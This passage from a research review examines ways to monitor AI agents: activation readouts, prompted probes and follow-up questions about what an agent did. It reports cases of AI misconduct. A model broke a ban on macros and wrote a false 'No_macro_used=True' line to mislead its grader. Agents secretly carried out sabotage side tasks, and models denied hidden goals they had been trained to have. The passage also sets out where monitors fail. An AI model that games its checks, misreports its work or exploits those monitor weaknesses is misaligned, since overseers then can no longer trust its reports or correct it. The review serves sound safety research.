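Stating the roles at random hurts reconstruction no more than omitting them. Always reversing them does no harm, because the reconstructor can learn to reverse them back. The initial training on sensible summaries makes consistent reversal unlikely, but random guessing is a realistic risk when correct roles can improve reconstruction by at most two percentage points. The argument would be weaker if roles made up a much larger share of the activation, and nobody seems to have measured that share.

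The closest evidence comes from Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026). He changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes noticeably affected the reconstruction, though this is a lower bound because the test misses many claims that matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting a claim also removes its topic, which a role swap would keep.

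Dingeto also trained NLAs on artificial stories whose facts he knew. In all five standard runs, the two parts developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false words. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the description put her at a market with a mirror. Replacing "mirror" with another word made the reconstruction worse.

Other results from the same work suggest that the reconstructor does use word order. Shuffling the words of a description left only 37% of the reconstruction score, although shuffled text is unlike anything the reconstructor was trained on, which could explain much of the drop. Masking function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of") left 85%. Lists of function words often include "not" and "by", but an average over web text is weak evidence about the few sentences whose meaning depends on them.

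### A test with minimal pairs

Nobody appears to have published a test of LatentQA decoders, activation oracles or NLAs on negated sentences or swapped roles. Dawlah and colleagues, who found almost no role information in J-space, left such a comparison for future work.

A good test could use a sentence like "The model deceived the auditor", its role-swapped version, the passives of both, and a negated version of each. A judge would see only the readout's description of the activation at the full stop and say who did what to whom. A linear probe trained on the same activations would show whether a failure comes from the readout.

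Researchers could test the argument about reconstruction by swapping the roles in a correct description and checking whether the rebuilt activation moves towards that of the swapped sentence. They should repeat the test with a reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer, so that the two don't share a private code. Dingeto found that with such a reconstructor, most of the dependence on false words disappeared, while the dependence on true claims remained.

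A fair test of an NLA should compare the swap with a harmless rewording that changes about the same number of words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) shows why, using sentence embeddings. Reversing a decision usually changes a word or two, while restating it changes nearly every word. Without a control for word overlap, reversal moved the embedding less than restatement in all 180 cases. With that control, reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 cases.

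A readout might also pass by recovering the nearby text and inferring the answer from it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that descriptions of activations added nothing beyond the input text on some tasks. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description, and it still reached an FVE of 0.64. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by giving an oracle activations from the same tokens preceded by different text. In the reviewer example, the tokens could be "The release goes live tonight", once after the reviewer has approved and once after the reviewer has refused.

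### Adding an instruction before the probe reads

A monitor can use less compute by having the monitored model compute the relation and then reading the result with an ordinary probe. The monitor adds a question such as "Did the reviewer approve this release?" after the plan and probes the activations that follow. At that point, attention can combine information about "reviewer", "approval" and "without", and the model can do the multiplication that a linear probe can't. In support of this idea, Doan and colleagues found that whether two polarities agreed was readable just before the model answered a question about them. The monitor can discard the added text afterwards, so the agent's work continues unchanged.

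Tillman and Mossing (2025) introduced this method as prompted probing. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that Tillman and Mossing found that describing the task improved safety monitoring on unfamiliar data, but that they tested only a version of GPT-4o with limited changes to one dataset.

David and Fomin varied the instruction step by step to find out which part helps. They trained probes to separate malicious from harmless requests in three open models, and always tested on a dataset that the probe hadn't seen in training. These are the average changes in percentage points compared with no added text, where "detection" is the share of malicious requests caught when the probe may flag 1% of harmless ones:

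| Added instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B, detection | Gemma 4 12B, AUROC | Gemma 4 12B, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | −9.1 | +0.6 | +17.3 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | −8.4 | +2.7 | +17.6 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +19.6 | +3.2 | +24.2 |

The third model, Qwen3.5 9B, already had a near-perfect AUROC and changed little. In the other two, asking for a classification improved the ranking almost equally whether or not the instruction explained what the classes meant. But naming the classes mattered at the strict threshold a deployed monitor would need.

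It is odd that "A or B" helps at all. David and Fomin suggest that a request to classify may make the input easier to read in general, or may only trigger the model's existing tendency to judge whether a request is harmful. A model probably has no such tendency to check whether a particular reviewer approved a particular release, so a monitor for the approval rule should name that relation in its instruction. David and Fomin's data can't show that the instruction makes relations readable, because malicious and harmless requests in these datasets often differ in topic.

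### Asking the agent what it did

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used follow-up questions to detect lies and sabotage. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the last reply contained a statement the model had reason to believe was false. In many transcripts, a user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies truthfully or falsely.

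To monitor an agent, they add a question after each action and write the agent's answer for it, once as "No" and once as "Yes". The probe scores both versions for falsehood, and the monitor uses the difference. With invented scores, the reviewer example might look like this for the question "Did you deploy without the reviewer's approval?":

| What the agent did | Score after "No" | Score after "Yes" | Difference |
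|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed with approval | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Deployed without approval | 5 | 3 | +2 |

If the probe responds to the topic of approval, both of its scores rise and the effect cancels. The remaining signal depends on how the answer relates to what the agent did. The comparison neatly removes the topic signal that misleads many deception probes.

The researchers tested the method on agents with an ordinary task and instructions to pursue a hidden side task. For one collection of scenarios, SHADE-Arena, they asked, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 there and 0.980 on a second collection, BashArena. The strongest language models that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a false alarm rate of 1%, where one type of probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25–28 percentage points more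 of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3.

The wording of the question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen3.5 model, but by at most 0.06 on versions with 9 billion parameters or more. Small models may be unable to work out the answer even when asked.

These results are encouraging for the reviewer example, because "something the user did not ask for" is a relation between an action and a request. But the sabotage steps and honest steps weren't minimal pairs. An agent working on a side task usually handles different files and commands, so some of the success may come from detecting a difference in topic. The experiments also didn't test swapped roles, and the probes don't target true statements that mislead.

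In a different test, two models denied having the same hidden goal in transcripts with the same structure. The denial was true for one model and false for the other, and a probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models trained to have hidden goals, AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.997. Probing had no clear advantage over questioning here. The probabilities the models gave to admitting or denying a lie had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. But the self-report did worse than the best probes at catching sabotage with few false alarms.

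Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the general objection that a model asked follow-up questions may draw new conclusions from the whole context. If so, an alarm would show that the agent can recognise a violation when questioned, not that it recognised the violation when it acted. That is enough for stopping a forbidden deployment, but it is weaker evidence that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

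### Reading the plan as text

If the agent has written "deploy without the reviewer's approval", a second language model can read the sentence with its word order and negation intact. That model can still misjudge the negation, as models often did on Yoon and colleagues' questions.

Activation-based methods find it hard to outperform a capable model that reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess facts about writers, such as their native language. It was usually more accurate with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text, so the descriptions contained information it couldn't report directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text. Bazzani and Mossing also cite an experiment in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt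 would alter a model's behaviour.

The text monitors in *Telling FIBS* were at a disadvantage because they didn't see the agents' reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this comparison because future models may not write down their reasoning in a form people can rely on. A monitor that reads the reasoning could do better as long as the reasoning is honest and complete.

Reading activations has a clearer advantage over reading the model's output when the output omits the important part. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training task that prohibited macros, a kind of reusable code. Claude Mythos Preview used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. A careful reader could notice that the script contradicts this line. The NLA's descriptions added that the model meant to mislead whoever graded the task, a motive that appeared nowhere in its output. NLAs often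 invent details, so such a description is a lead for investigators to confirm by other means.

NLAs also take too much compute to run on everything an agent does. They generate hundreds of tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A developer who reads only a sample of tokens can miss a brief signal. In one of the team's safety tests, NLAs run on 50 random tokens per response revealed less awareness of being tested than the model had openly written down.
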